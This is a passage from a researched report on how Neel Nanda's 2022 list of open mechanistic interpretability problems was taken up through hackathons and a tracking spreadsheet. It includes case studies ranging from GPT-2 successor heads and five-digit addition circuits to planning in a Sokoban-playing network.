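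Another winning team, Jason Hoelscher-Obermaier, Oscar Persson and Jochem Hölscher, tested ROME, a method for changing a single fact in a language model by editing its weights. After an edit that placed the Louvre in Rome, mentioning the Louvre made the model answer "Rome" to unrelated prompts, such as one about where Barack Obama is from. The standard measure of side effects did not detect this, and the team proposed a stricter one.

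### The January 2023 hackathon

The list was out by the next interpretability event, which started on 20 January and gave teams of two to six people 48 hours. The event page for Alignment Jam (2023), Apart's hackathon series, linked to the list as a source of ideas. In his quickstart guide, Nanda told participants to watch an hour-long video on transformers, skim the TransformerLens demo, copy it into a new Colab notebook, pick a problem and start. He advised them to avoid technical set-up and to look things up only when stuck.

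He expected participants to make headway on any A problem and perhaps on some B problems, though he estimated that A problems would take at least a few days and B problems at least several weeks. He recommended the algorithmic problems to anyone who wanted a satisfying ending. He also thought it completely fine to spend the whole weekend learning.

The event drew 15 submissions, ten fewer than in November. Participants again rated one another's work from one to five stars on five criteria: relevance to safety, contribution to mechanistic interpretability, novelty, generality and reproducibility. Nanda then chose four winners. Some of the output was teaching material, such as Heimersheim's how-to, dated 24 January, which LessWrong's *Alignment Jam* page lists among the posts that came from the hackathons.

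Joseph Miller and Clement Neo asked how GPT-2 selects "a" or "an" before producing the word that follows. They compared "I climbed the apple tree and picked" with the same sentence about a lemon tree. They found the MLP layer where the preference for "an" rose most, then patched its neurons one at a time. This showed that a single neuron in GPT-2 Large was crucial for predicting "an". The question was the first thing they investigated rather than one they had carefully chosen, and they moved to the large model because they couldn't find a suitable prompt for the small one.

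Nanda found the patching results convincing and the rest of the evidence weaker. Miller and Neo published *We Found An Neuron in GPT-2* three weeks after the event. They wrote that they still didn't have a full answer to their original question. They had found a neuron that promotes "an", but they hadn't found how the model determines that the word after it will begin with a vowel.

Chris Mathwin and Guillaume Corlouer tried to find the whole circuit a model uses to choose "he" or "she" to match a name earlier in the text. They combined Nanda's exploratory notebook with ACDC, a tool that searches for circuits automatically. Their circuit kept 65% of the model's performance with 5% of its heads, counting each head separately at each token position. Nanda thought the 5% figure made the circuit seem smaller than it was, because most positions in a sentence are irrelevant to the task and easy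 to leave out. He also questioned the corrupted prompts, which replaced the name with "That person", because this comparison also picked up the parts of the model that look for a name. Using a name of the opposite gender would have isolated how the model determines gender.

A weekend is long enough to find a counterexample, as the ROME team did, because a few prompts with obviously wrong answers are enough to prove that an edit has side effects. It is also long enough to show that one part of one model matters on a particular set of prompts, as Miller and Neo did. Explaining a whole mechanism takes more prompts, better controls and tests in other models. Mathwin and Corlouer described their circuit as preliminary and called for further work to refine it.

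## How many problems were taken up: the public record

There is no full account of which problems in the 2022 list people worked on. The best record is Jay Bailey's *200 Concrete Problems In Interpretability Spreadsheet*. A copy from September 2025 shows the first 98 problems, of which 17 have a link to finished work, 70 are blank, and 11 have only a person's declared interest or an entry that is hard to classify. For the remaining 241 problems, the fullest available record is the Coda copy, which shows work on four.

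These numbers measure how often someone linked a problem to a piece of work. A link doesn't show that the work solved the problem, or that its authors had seen the list.

### How the spreadsheet works

Bailey read Nanda's posts and wanted all the problems in a single document, ideally one that could be sorted by difficulty. The spreadsheet was mainly meant to help people browse for a problem that interested them, and secondarily to help them find collaborators and avoid duplicating one another's work. Each row summarizes a problem, but much of the context didn't fit, so Bailey advised reading the original post before starting.

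Two columns record activity. "Existing Work" is for completed posts, papers and other documents. "Currently Working On" is for drafts, brainstorms and people who want to work on a problem but haven't produced anything yet. Bailey asked people to date their entries in the second column so readers could tell how recently someone had expressed interest.

To add an entry, a person left a comment on the sheet and Bailey approved it. Bailey also invited people to report work by others. A finished project therefore appears only if someone who knew about both the project and the sheet noticed that it matched a listed problem and left a comment.

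### The first 98 problems

The count below includes a row under "linked work" if someone had entered a finished piece of work for that problem, however good it was and however well it fitted. Three rows are doubtful:

- At 3.3, someone pasted links over the text of the problem. *Card View for COP* preserves the original, which asks how a small network does modular addition. The links are about finding the maximum of a list, and the same work appears at 3.5, where it belongs.
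- At 3.21, the entry is a person's first name and a code repository. The Coda copy puts it under work in progress, so nobody had claimed that it was finished.
- At 3.31, the entry is a forum post that the contributor offered as relevant only "conceptually".

| Category | Problems | Linked work | Doubtful | Interest only | Blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy language models (1.1–1.23) | 23 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 22 |
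| Circuits in real models (2.1–2.38) | 38 | 6 | 0 | 5 | 27 |
| Algorithmic tasks (3.1–3.33) | 33 | 9 | 3 | 1 | 20 |
| Superposition (4.1–4.4 only) | 4 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| All | 98 | 17 | 3 | 8 | 70 |

The 17 rows cover fewer than 17 separate projects, since problems 2.37 and 3.8 both link to the same explanation of how a transformer adds numbers.

The spreadsheet keeps Nanda's grade ranges, so it is a better guide to difficulty than the Coda copy. Among problems with a single grade, 7 of the 13 As have linked work (9 counting the doubtful rows), as do 8 of the 46 Bs, 2 of the 18 Cs and neither of the two Ds. Of the 19 problems with a range such as B–C, only 3.31 has linked work, and that row is doubtful.

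The apparent preference for easy problems, which Nanda had told beginners to choose, could equally be a preference for algorithmic problems, since 9 of the 13 A problems are algorithmic. Among the algorithmic problems, 4 of the 9 A problems and 5 of the 11 B problems have linked work, which is about the same rate. But three of those five B problems have only a research paper linked to them, and the papers are weak evidence of what newcomers chose.

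The problems on toy language models had the lowest uptake. None of the 23 has linked work, although Nanda had trained and released the models for this kind of project. None is a plain A problem, and many are open comparisons, such as how models with three or four layers differ from a two-layer model, that don't name a behaviour to explain. That may have put people off, as it had the newcomer who opened the one-layer model and felt lost, but the sheet doesn't record why people passed over a problem.

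### The other 241 problems

The Coda copy has all 339 entries, and 22 of them have notes. Of these 22, 13 mention existing work, 12 mention someone currently working on the problem, and 3 mention both. Fewer notes are visible in the main table, because those that consist only of a link appear blank there. The card view shows a label for existing work even where the link is missing.

From problem 4.5 onwards, four problems have existing work listed (6.18, 6.19, 6.20 and 8.8), and five show only that someone is interested in them. The other 232 are blank. Nobody has added a note to any of the 119 problems on training dynamics, image models and learned features.

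The Coda copy, however, is missing a lot. In the first 98 rows, it lists existing work for only 8 of the 17 problems that have it in the spreadsheet. Its latest dated entry is no later than April 2024, while the spreadsheet's entries run to May 2025. It also has three claims that the spreadsheet lacks, including one from July 2023 on problem 2.20, which is blank in the spreadsheet. People evidently added themselves to one record but not the other.

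If the Coda copy omitted the same share of work in the later rows, the true number there would be eight or nine. Adding these to the 17 gives about 25 problems with linked work out of 339, or between 7% and 8%. The estimate is rough because it scales up from only four entries, three of which are adjacent and describe almost the same task.

Most of the recorded work is near the start of the list, and the gaps in the Coda copy don't explain this. Within that copy, 9 of the first 98 problems have existing work (counting 3.31), compared with 4 of the other 241. Perhaps people read from the top and stopped when they found something to work on. The learned-feature problems may also have left less to record, since someone who spends an afternoon looking through neurons on Neuroscope may have nothing to link to.

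Fewer people were involved than the number of entries suggests. The person who built the Coda copy made 5 of its 12 current-work claims, all five on superposition and within three weeks in the spring of 2023. The main table's third column, "Help Wanted", which was for people who wanted collaborators or a mentor, shows no entries.

### Answered, or taken up because of the list?

A listed problem counts as taken up only if someone publicly recorded starting on it or produced work on it because of the list. People who never saw the list can also answer a listed problem. The spreadsheet mixes the two cases, and it doesn't record who the authors were or what gave them the idea. The type of work gives some indication of whether the list prompted it.

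| Type of linked work | Problems | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Notebook, code, informal document, course or hackathon project | 2.12, 2.18, 2.19, 3.1, 3.4, 3.5, 3.6, 3.9 | 8 |
| Blog or forum post | 2.2, 2.37, 3.8, 4.1, 4.4 | 5 |
| Research paper only | 2.7, 3.10, 3.11, 3.12 | 4 |

Of the projects on record, the eight informal ones are the most likely to be work that newcomers did because of the list. Six of them are on A problems. One is in a folder for a university course's final project. Another, on problem 2.12, is the pronoun circuit that Mathwin and Corlouer worked on at the January 2023 hackathon. The hackathon's event page had linked to the list.

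The posts are harder to judge, and the evidence for a single row can be mixed. Problem 2.2 is about how models continue sequences such as "1 2 3 4". Its entry cites a forum post, a paper that continued the post's work, and a preliminary hackathon project. In the Coda copy, the hackathon participant describes the project in the first person as work on this problem. That is good evidence that somebody took the problem up, but it doesn't show whether the post and the paper were written with the list in mind.

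The papers are the weakest evidence. Problem 2.7 is about how models recall facts, and the sheet links it to a 2023 paper on that subject by Mor Geva and three co-authors. Researchers were already studying factual recall, and the problem's suggested starting point is earlier work, the experiments behind the ROME editing method. The link shows that somebody noticed the paper was relevant, but it isn't evidence that Geva and the others got the question from Nanda.

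Problem 3.10 suggests training a model on graph theory problems and interpreting it. The linked paper is *Understanding Transformer Reasoning Capabilities via Graph Algorithms* (2024), by Sanford, Fatemi and colleagues, most of them at Google. They prove how deep and wide a transformer must be to solve various graph problems, then measure how accurately trained models solve them. A newcomer can use these results to see which problems a small model could learn, but they don't explain how a particular trained model gets its answers, which was the aim of Problem 3.10.

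*A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task* (Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues, 2024) reverse engineers a small transformer. It is listed under problem 3.12, which covers models trained on automata (simple machines that move between states according to fixed rules). But its model finds paths through trees, so the paper would fit the graph problem at 3.10 better. The Coda copy lists one of its authors as working on a different problem since April 2023, so at least one of them knew of the list, although this doesn't show that the list led to the paper.

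The preference for easy problems is clearer without the four problems that have only a paper. The number of A problems taken up stays at 7 of 13, while the number of B problems falls from 8 to 5 of 46 and the number of C problems from 2 to 1 of 18.

Two examples from the later rows show how hard it is to tell where an idea came from. Problem 8.8 asks whether the methods for analysing transformers work on a decision transformer, a model that chooses actions to reach a given reward. Joseph's *Decision Transformer Interpretability* describes a project that tests this, which began as the final project for ARENA, a training course. Joseph credits the idea to a suggestion by Paul Colognese, who may have got it from the list or thought of it independently.

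Problems 6.18 to 6.20 ask for automatic ways to find previous token heads, duplicate token heads and induction heads, with a bonus for adding them to TransformerLens. The library now has a function for this, described in TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.head_detector module*. It compares a head's attention pattern with the pattern that a given kind of head should have, and its three built-in options are the same three kinds. Despite this close match, a library with so many users studying attention heads might well have gained such a tool without the list.

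### No agreed test for "solved"

The sheet has no column for whether a problem is solved. "Existing Work" requires a completed document, but a document can be complete while the question remains open. Contributors' descriptions vary a good deal. One wrote at 3.4, "I believe this project presents a partial solution", and the note at 3.11 says that a paper "may tackle" the problem. The entry at 2.2 mentions "related" and "preliminary" work.

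Only three of the 17 entries record an answer. Two state that addition "is now explained". The third, at 4.1, gives one researcher's view that the answer to a question about superposition is yes. The other 11 are little more than links.

The entry for addition, 2.37, also shows how a question can change as people work on it. Nanda put this problem under "Studying larger models", and the aim was to find out how a large language model adds two-digit numbers. Two of the entry's three links lead to posts about a toy transformer that does subtraction. A good explanation of the toy model might suggest what to look for in a large one, but it wouldn't show that the large model works the same way.

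Some problems couldn't have a final answer. Problem 1.1 is to see how far a researcher can get in reverse engineering a neuron, and several others are invitations to "choose your own adventure". Even when a problem has a definite answer, there is no agreed threshold for a good enough explanation, so two people could read the same notebook and reasonably disagree about whether it solves the problem.

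The *RL interpretability* page in the Coda copy lists 21 of the 22 reinforcement learning problems. It leaves out 8.8, apparently because it hides problems with existing work. Hiding them helps avoid duplicated work, but it could also steer newcomers away from a problem that someone had only begun to answer.

### Why the counts err in both directions

The sheet omits some relevant work. Miller and Neo published their study of the "an" neuron after the January 2023 hackathon. It would fit problem 2.13, which is to find and explain a language behaviour of one's own choice, but that row is blank. Michelle Lo's weekend project used GPT-3 to describe neurons, as problem 6.39 suggests, but the Coda copy has no note there. Even a 2023 paper that Nanda co-wrote is missing. It covers how Othello-GPT, a small transformer that predicts moves in a board game, represents the board. Problem 3.20 is about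 the features inside that model, and its row is also blank.

A beginner who spent two weeks on a problem and got nowhere had even less reason to leave a comment. The record contains almost no information about failed attempts, so we can't calculate a success rate.

Other entries make the total look too high. Eight problems have only an expression of interest, and Bailey's column accepts people who only want to work on a problem. Seven of the eight claims are dated, and by September 2025 six of those were at least eight months old and the seventh was more than three months old. Going by Nanda's time estimates, most of these people had probably either stopped by then or finished without reporting it, but the sheet doesn't show which.

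Some linked work may also be older than the list. Problem 2.18 is to find out whether the IOI circuit appears in other copies of GPT-2 Small, and an entry in the November 2022 hackathon had already covered one such copy. The sheet has no date for the document linked at 2.18.

Overcounting can affect at most the 17 linked problems, but undercounting can affect any of the 70 blank rows, since people may have worked on those problems without reporting it. So 17 is a poor upper limit on how many of the 98 problems people tried. It is a more reasonable upper limit on the recorded cases in which the list led someone to finish a piece of work, and excluding the papers lowers that limit to 13.

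Five new people added claims after July 2024, by which time Nanda no longer recommended the list as a source of problems. Three of them chose problems that already had linked work.

### Other measures of take-up

Votes on LessWrong show how much attention the posts received, but they are a poor guide to how much work followed. In the forum's index of Nanda's series, the introduction has a score of 108, the post on toy language models 40, the posts on superposition and algorithmic problems 34 and 33, and the post on circuits in real models 16. The toy-model post scored more than twice as high as the circuits post, but the sheet lists no finished work for the toy-model post and work on six problems for the circuits post.

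Nobody appears to have published a count of papers that cite the list, and such a count would miss people who used the list without citing it. Brinkmann and colleagues cite TransformerLens and several of Nanda's papers but not the list, even though one of them had signed up for a problem on it.

The remaining evidence is testimony from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation with its own interpretability team, which wrote in 2024 that earlier project lists such as Nanda's had been "very useful for people breaking into the field". The team was in a good position to know, since it worked in the field and met people entering it, but it gave no numbers and was introducing a new list of its own. A list can also help someone enter the field without the sheet recording it, for instance if they read the motivation for a problem, tried it for a few days and then moved on to a question of their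 own.

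## What became of individual problems

The eight cases below range from a beginner's experiment with five artificial features to several teams' work on how a game-playing network plans ahead. The 2022 list's influence is documented in one case, where the author credits it. It is plausible in six others, where the work closely matches a listed problem. Some of that work came out of the hackathons and notebooks around the list, but there is no clear statement that the list prompted it. In the last case the connection looks coincidental, because researchers were already pursuing the question.

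### Features of unequal rarity (4.4)

Elhage, Hume and colleagues made every feature in their toy model equally rare, unlike real features. Problem 4.4 is to find out what changes when some features are much rarer than others. In *Effects of Non-Uniform Sparsity on Superposition in Toy Models*, Jain (2024) names the list as the source of the question. Jain had long wanted to get into interpretability without knowing how, and used the problem to get comfortable with the field's methods. In the *200 Concrete Problems In Interpretability Spreadsheet*, somebody (apparently Jain) signed up for 4.4 on 27 September 2024. The post came out seven weeks later, on 14 November, which is consistent with Nanda's B grade for the problem.

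Using the version with five features and two dimensions, Jain gave the features different probabilities of being absent and tried four arrangements, each from eight random starts. The most important features were the most common in one arrangement and the rarest in another. In a third, rarity was random, and in the fourth, all features were equally important but each was rarer than the last.

No run represented all five features, whereas the original model did when every feature was rare. Runs represented at most four, and often three. The important features had their own dimensions when they were also the common ones, but when they were rare, all the features the model kept shared dimensions.

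Jain also trained a larger version, with 80 features and 20 dimensions, and estimated how many features it represented from the Frobenius norm of the weights (the square root of the sum of their squares). If each represented feature contributes a vector of length about 1 and each dropped feature contributes nothing, the square of the norm is roughly the number of represented features. The norm was 7.55 when the features were equally rare and between 4.98 and 6.6 when their rarity varied. These norms imply about 57 represented features in the first case and about 25 to 44 in the second.

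Jain concluded that equal rarity will most likely always allow more features, but the evidence for "always" is thin. The number of features a toy model can hold depends heavily on their overall rarity, and Jain doesn't report keeping average rarity the same in the two conditions, so some of the gap may come from a difference in average rarity.

When all the features were equally important, the model dropped the most common ones, the opposite of what Jain expected. One commenter suggested that common features interfere with the others more often, so dropping one makes room for several rare ones. Another thought the model might always predict a feature that is nearly always present, without needing a direction for it. Jain, who was still looking for an explanation, replied that the effect had appeared only when the features were equally important.

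This is the clearest case of the list working as Nanda had hoped. It supplied a question that a newcomer could partly answer, but the code came from elsewhere. Jain thanks Callum McDougall for creating the ARENA course, whose snippets "reduced a lot of resistance" in running the experiments.

### Does dropout favour single neurons? (4.1)

Dropout sets a random share of a network's internal values to zero at each training step. Problem 4.1 is to find out whether dropout gives the toy model a privileged basis, which would encourage its features to line up with individual neurons.

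The ordinary toy model has no such reason, as a little algebra shows. It computes

$$x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b)$$

Rotating all the feature directions together replaces $W$ with $RW$ for some rotation $R$. The product becomes $W^\top R^\top R W$, and since $R^\top R$ is the identity, the output is the same for every orientation. Dropout inserts a matrix $D$, with random zeros on its diagonal, between the two copies of $W$. The product after the rotation is $W^\top R^\top D R W$, and the $R$s no longer cancel, because $D$ zeroes particular neurons. So the orientation can matter, but the algebra doesn't show which one training will produce.

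Lewis Smith ran the experiment and reports in *Dropout can create a privileged basis in the ReLU output model* that features can line up with neurons, but that the behaviour is fairly complex, with at least three regimes depending on the dropout rate. The results on superposition were less conclusive. The spreadsheet's summary of this work, that Smith "thinks the answer is yes", leaves out the dependence on the dropout rate.

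Edoardo Pona studied the same model at a hackathon, focusing mainly on superposition. According to *Superposition and Dropout*, the five-feature model with dropout formed nothing more complex than antipodal pairs (two features pointing in opposite directions along one line), so it never represented all five features. Its features also lined up with the neurons. Pona found that dropout generally inhibits superposition, with an exception involving features of unequal importance.

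The evidence that the list influenced the work is weak in both cases. Pona could likely have come across the list at a hackathon, but calls the event the second Alignment Jam. That could mean Apart's interpretability hackathon of January 2023, whose page linked to the list, or an event held before the list existed. The only visible connection between Smith's post and the list is that someone entered the post in the spreadsheet.

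### Sorting a list and finding its maximum (3.1 and 3.5)

Problem 3.1 is to interpret a transformer that sorts lists of fixed length. Given an input like "START 4 6 2 9 MID", the transformer outputs "2 4 6 9". The spreadsheet links the problem to a code repository called "One attention head is all you need".

One head could be enough if no number repeats. After writing 4, the model has to write the smallest number in the list that is larger than 4. A head can do this if the number just written sets the query and the attention score is highest for the next number up. The head then copies the number it attends to. Repeated numbers are harder because, after writing 4, the model also has to work out whether to write another 4. A good answer to 3.1 would have to explain how the trained model handles repeats. The influence is plausible, but the spreadsheet doesn't date the repository or explain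 how its author chose the task.

Work on finding the maximum of a list went much further. On 10 July 2023, the spreadsheet gained two entries under problem 3.5: a notebook on the task, and a file in Jason Gross's code repository that began to state the explanation in Coq, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Gross later co-wrote *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), which uses the maximum of $K$ numbers as its test case.

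The idea is to use an explanation of a model to prove that the model is accurate. Running the model on every input and counting the right answers is always a proof that needs no explanation, but with four numbers from 0 to 99, it takes 100 million runs. An explanation should make a shorter proof possible.

A simplified version shows where the saving comes from. Take a model with one attention head, and leave aside the effect of position and the direct path from the input to the output. The explanation is that the head attends mostly to the largest number, $M$, and copies it. Suppose that on some input

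- $M$ gets at least a share $a$ of the attention,
- attending to $M$ favours $M$ over every other answer by at least $m$ logits, and
- attending to any other number favours a wrong answer over $M$ by at most $d$ logits.

Then the model prefers $M$ to any wrong answer by at least

$$a\,m - (1-a)\,d$$

If this is positive, the model is right. The values of $m$ and $d$ come from a 10,000-entry table with one row for each number attended to and one column for each possible answer. The attention scores need a table of similar size. Checking the tables takes far less work than running the model on 100 million lists.

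However, the proof has to assume the worst case. The bound combines the $m$ for one number with the $d$ for another, even though the two may never occur together. For some lists it will fail to show that the model is right even though it is, so the proven accuracy is below the true accuracy. *Compact Proofs* reports the same tradeoff on a larger scale. More understanding gave more efficient proofs, and the main obstacle was what the paper calls compounding structureless errors, which are small deviations from the explanation that follow no pattern. The proof has to allow for all of them pushing in the wrong direction at once, and the allowances build up.

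The method also provides a test of how good an answer is, which the list lacked. *Compact Proofs* measures the quality of an explanation by the gap between the proven and the true accuracy. A vague or wrong explanation gives a loose bound, however convincing it sounds.

So far, the method has worked only on one-layer models without MLPs. The researchers couldn't shorten the part of the proof about copying by much, and they acknowledge that the proofs gave no qualitatively new insight into the model. They suggest settling for guarantees about typical errors instead of worst-case errors.

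Somebody recorded the early Coq work as work in progress on problem 3.5, so by the spreadsheet's standard people did take the problem up. It is less clear whether the open-problem list first suggested the task. Finding the maximum of a list is an obvious choice for someone who wants the simplest task an attention head can do, and the eventual paper is more about proofs than about maxima.

### Five-digit addition (3.8)

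Problem 3.8 is to interpret a small transformer that adds or subtracts five-digit numbers. The fullest answer began as a hackathon entry with no experiments, *Towards Interpretability of 5 digit addition* (Quirke, 2023). Quirke started from Nanda's observation that when a one-layer transformer learns to add five-digit numbers, its error on each of the six answer digits falls in a separate sudden drop, and the order of the drops varies from run to run. Quirke proposed that the model learns a few simple tasks for each column. Adding the two digits and ignoring carries would get about half the digits right. Passing a carry to the next column would fix another 45%, and the remaining 5% would need a carry that passes through a column whose digits add up to 9.

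The entry lists experiments that could test this and says Quirke had not run them because of a lack of time and a "low level of knowledge" of neural network analysis and TransformerLens. Quirke then did the work with Fazl Barez of Apart Research and the University of Oxford. In *Understanding Addition in Transformers* (2023), they analysed a model with one layer and three attention heads, which had seen about 1.8 million of the 10 billion possible questions. Each experiment ran in a few minutes in a Colab notebook. The paper was published at ICLR 2024, one of the main machine learning conferences.

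People add from the right because carries move left. The model has to write the leftmost digit first, so it needs to know about a carry before it has written the columns that produce it. For the middle digits of the answer, its method amounts to this rule. Let $s_i$ be the sum of the two digits in column $i$, counting from the right. The answer digit is

$$a_i = (s_i + c_i) \bmod 10$$

where $c_i$ is 1 if $s_{i-1} \ge 10$, or if $s_{i-1} = 9$ and $s_{i-2} \ge 10$, and is otherwise 0. Each head handles one column. One adds the digits in column $i$. Another checks whether the next column to the right carries, adds up to exactly 9, or does neither. The last checks whether the column beyond that carries. The MLP then combines the three results.

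To test the division of labour, Quirke and Barez replaced each head's output with its average. On questions without carries, doing this to either carry head raised the loss only from 0.05 to 0.08, while doing it to the head that adds the digits raised it to 3.7. A second model, with a different random start and a slightly different answer format, added numbers in essentially the same way.

The rule also predicts where the model should fail. In 445 + 555 = 1000, a carry starts in the units column and passes through two columns that each add up to 9. The leading 1 therefore depends on a column three places to its right, but the rule uses only columns up to two places to the right. Quirke and Barez found that the model had high loss on such questions. This is better evidence for the rule than a good fit to the sums the model gets right, because the rule predicted a weakness that they could then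 check for.

Two parts remained open. The MLP would need to distinguish 60 combinations of results from the heads ($10 \times 3 \times 2$) and give the right digit for each. Quirke and Barez argued that it is large enough to memorise them, but wrote that they hadn't proven this experimentally. The model also treats the first two answer digits differently and learns the second much faster than the middle ones, and they hadn't worked out how.

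Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) returned to the long carries in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*. They used models with two or three layers and trained them on many more examples with cascades of carries. These models give each column one of three values: 1 if it certainly carries, 0 if it certainly doesn't, and U, for uncertain, if its digits add up to 9. To combine two neighbouring values, the model keeps the left one unless it is U, in which case it takes the right one. It works out every carry before it writes the first digit of the answer. For 555 + 448, the values are U, U and 1, which combine to 1, so the answer starts with 1.

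They trained 46 models on addition, subtraction or both. Of these, 29 got fewer than ten questions wrong in a million, and the 27 of those trained on addition or on both operations (mixed models) all contained the same set of subtasks. One five-digit addition model retained 94% of its accuracy when they kept only 48 of its 152 nodes (parts of the network at particular token positions) and replaced the rest with averages. With 48 random nodes, it retained none. A harsher test, which replaced the rest with values from other questions, lowered the 94% to 62%, so the circuit is less self-contained than the higher figure suggests. Problem 3.8 also covers subtraction, but models trained only on subtraction mostly missed the accuracy target, and the team studied it through the mixed models.

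The follow-up describes the original one-layer model as less capable than the first paper did. In its example of a failure, the model answered 0901 instead of 1001 for 555 + 446. By the rule above, the model should get the leading digit wrong but the hundreds digit right, because the carry passes through only one column of nines before reaching the hundreds. Either the model handled even short cascades unreliably or the rule slightly overstates its ability.

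The follow-up also gives a reason to doubt that the 2023 explanation answers problem 2.37, on addition in large language models. It cites an analysis of Anthropic's production model Claude 3.5 Haiku, which found that the model adds by combining lookup tables with rough estimates of size instead of using a clean digit-by-digit method.

Nanda's influence on Quirke's project is documented, but the list's influence is only plausible. Quirke started by asking why five-digit addition has a sudden change for each digit, and why the changes come in the order they do. Problems 5.1 and 5.2 on the list are almost the same, but Quirke cites Nanda's earlier post and paper on the subject instead. The finished paper thanks Esben Kran for organising the hackathon, and Apart supported the project. The list and Quirke's project evidently both drew on the same observation by Nanda, so the project could have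 happened without the list.

### Continuing a sequence (2.2)

Problem 2.2 is to find out how a model continues familiar sequences. For example, GPT-2 Small completes "If today is Monday, tomorrow is" with "Tuesday". *Mechanistically interpreting time in GPT-2 small*, posted on 16 April 2023, is the earliest work that the spreadsheet links to this problem. Gould, Ho and two colleagues wrote it under Arthur Conmy's supervision.

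They switched off heads one at a time and converted each head's output directly into scores for the next token. Only one of the 144 heads, head 1 in layer 9, ranked the right day above the other six for every starting day. Another, head 3 in layer 10, mostly copied the current day. A stripped-down setup with these two heads and two MLP layers got all seven days right. It also worked on months, which had not been used to find it. The one exception was that it continued "July" with "Aug".

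On numbers up to 100, an even simpler setup built around the layer 9 head gave the right successor 83 times out of 100, although the full model did badly on the same prompts. In these tests, however, the researchers forced the heads to attend to the right word. The tests therefore show what the heads can do once they attend to "Monday", but not how the model directs their attention there.

The layer 9 head normally gave the current day only about 21% of its attention. When the team strengthened the model's internal signal for "tomorrow", the share rose to 59%, and when they reversed the signal, it fell to 3%. They had reduced the head's operation for turning one day into the next to a single matrix, but wrote that its mechanism was unknown.

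Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, took up that question in December, with Conmy leading the project. They looked for similar heads in other models by a test that needs no prompts. For a token $t$, they computed

$$W_U\, W_{OV}\, \mathrm{MLP}_0(W_E\, t)$$

Here $W_E$ turns the token into a vector, the first MLP layer processes it, $W_{OV}$ is the combined effect of what the head picks up and writes, and $W_U$ turns the result into logits. If the input is "Monday" and "Tuesday" gets the highest score of all the days, the head passes for that token. A successor head is one that passes for more than half the tokens in a collection of numbers, days, months, letters and similar sequences. Such heads appear in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2, in models from 31 million to 12 billion parameters.

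A sparse autoencoder partly showed what information the heads use. For a number such as 13, the direction that mattered most for finding the successor was usually one shared with 3, 23, 33 and so on, so the model had a feature for each final digit. These features partly carried over to other sequences. A linear probe (a simple classifier that reads one property from a model's internal values) trained only on numbers gave the correct final digit for the positions of 94 of 102 tokens from other sequences, such as 2 for "February".

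The team could also edit the features. When they took the vector for "fifth", subtracted the feature for 5 and added the one for 7, the head produced "eighth". Edits to a larger digit worked in 89% of cases for the numbers 20 to 29 and 53% for months. Edits to a smaller digit mostly failed, because the heads favour larger numbers in general and the digit features don't account for this. No edits worked for letters or days of the week, including the original example, Monday to Tuesday. The explanation therefore covers an important part of what the heads do, but not all of it.

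The paper is also relevant to Problem 2.3, whose row in the spreadsheet is blank. That problem, a harder version of 2.2, is about how models number the items of a list when there is text between them. In one experiment, Gould and colleagues found that successor heads are necessary for numbered lists.

The April post recommends TransformerLens and Nanda's quickstart guide to newcomers but doesn't mention the list. The paper doesn't mention it either, though it thanks Nanda for a helpful discussion. The July 2023 hackathon project noted in the Coda copy has a documented connection to the list, and *Successor Heads* cites the project as related work, but the April post had already identified the head in layer 9. The list could still have prompted the post, since the team was using Nanda's related materials.

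### Three-letter acronyms (2.4)

The spreadsheet can omit an answer, as it does for the acronym problem. The problem's row lists one sign-up, from July 2023, and no finished work. Ten months later, *How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?* (2024) presented a circuit for the behaviour. The researchers found it with an existing technique, so their approach was much the same as that of the IOI work Nanda had offered as a model.

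*Successor Heads* contains an independent clue from a different model, Pythia-1.4B, where the head that Gould and colleagues studied most closely also helps write acronyms. After "Microsoft Test Manager (", for example, it was important for predicting "MT". The head typically attends most to the word that supplies the last letter of the next token, such as "Defense" when the next token is "OSD". This suggests how the model finds one of the letters, but not how it gets the others or keeps them in order. The examples also confirm that one token may contain one, two or all three of the letters, which is a practical difficulty with this problem.

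Three-letter acronyms are an unusual thing to study, so the close match with Nanda's problem makes it plausible that the idea came from the list. But the match is the only evidence, and a newcomer looking for a short, regular behaviour with an obvious right answer could have chosen acronyms without the list.

### Does a model-free agent plan? (8.15)

Guez and colleagues had trained agents to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Sokoban is a good test of planning because the player can't pull a box, so a careless push into a corner can make the level impossible to finish. Their network, called a DRC, had no built-in planner, but it did better with extra computation. According to *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), the share of levels it solved rose by 4.7% when it processed the opening position ten times before moving.

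Problem 8.15 calls for evidence from inside the network. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found internal values that predict the network's actions about 50 steps ahead. They report that this plan causally affects what the network does, and that it gets longer and better over the first few steps. They also noticed that the network often walks in circles at the start of a level. It uses these steps to compute, and training rewards it for doing so. This knowledge helped them extend the network to much larger puzzles than it had seen in training.

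Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied the same type of network in three stages. They trained probes to read planning-related concepts from its internal values, followed how plans took shape there, and then changed the plans to see whether the behaviour changed. The last stage matters most because a probe might pick up information that the network never uses. If the network follows an edited plan, it must be using that information.

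They also found that the plans appeared at the same point in training as the ability to benefit from extra thinking time, which links the internal evidence to the behaviour that Guez and colleagues had seen. The way the plans form strongly resembles a parallel search that works forwards and backwards at once. This comparison rests on qualitative analysis, so it is less certain than the finding that the plans exist and have effects.

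*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* examines the mechanism in more detail and finds that many of the network's channels (grids of internal values laid over the puzzle) directly represent how inclined the agent is to move in a given direction, either soon or later on.

Together, these papers answer Nanda's question for this network by showing that it does plan. They also settled, in practice, what should count as a plan, which had been much of the difficulty. The question turned out to be bigger than its C grade suggests. Taufeeque's paper has seven authors and Bush's has five, and work on the mechanism continued after both.

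The match between problem 8.15 and these papers looks coincidental. The Coda copy of the list records no work on the problem, and the papers build directly on Guez and colleagues, whose claim that a network without a planner had learned to plan was reason enough to look inside it. However, there is a link through Philip Quirke, who hadn't been able to run any experiments at the 2023 hackathon. A year later he was at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, and was second author of the first of these papers. His path supports hackathons as a way into the field more than it supports the list as the source of this question.

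### What the finished cases share, and one that stalled

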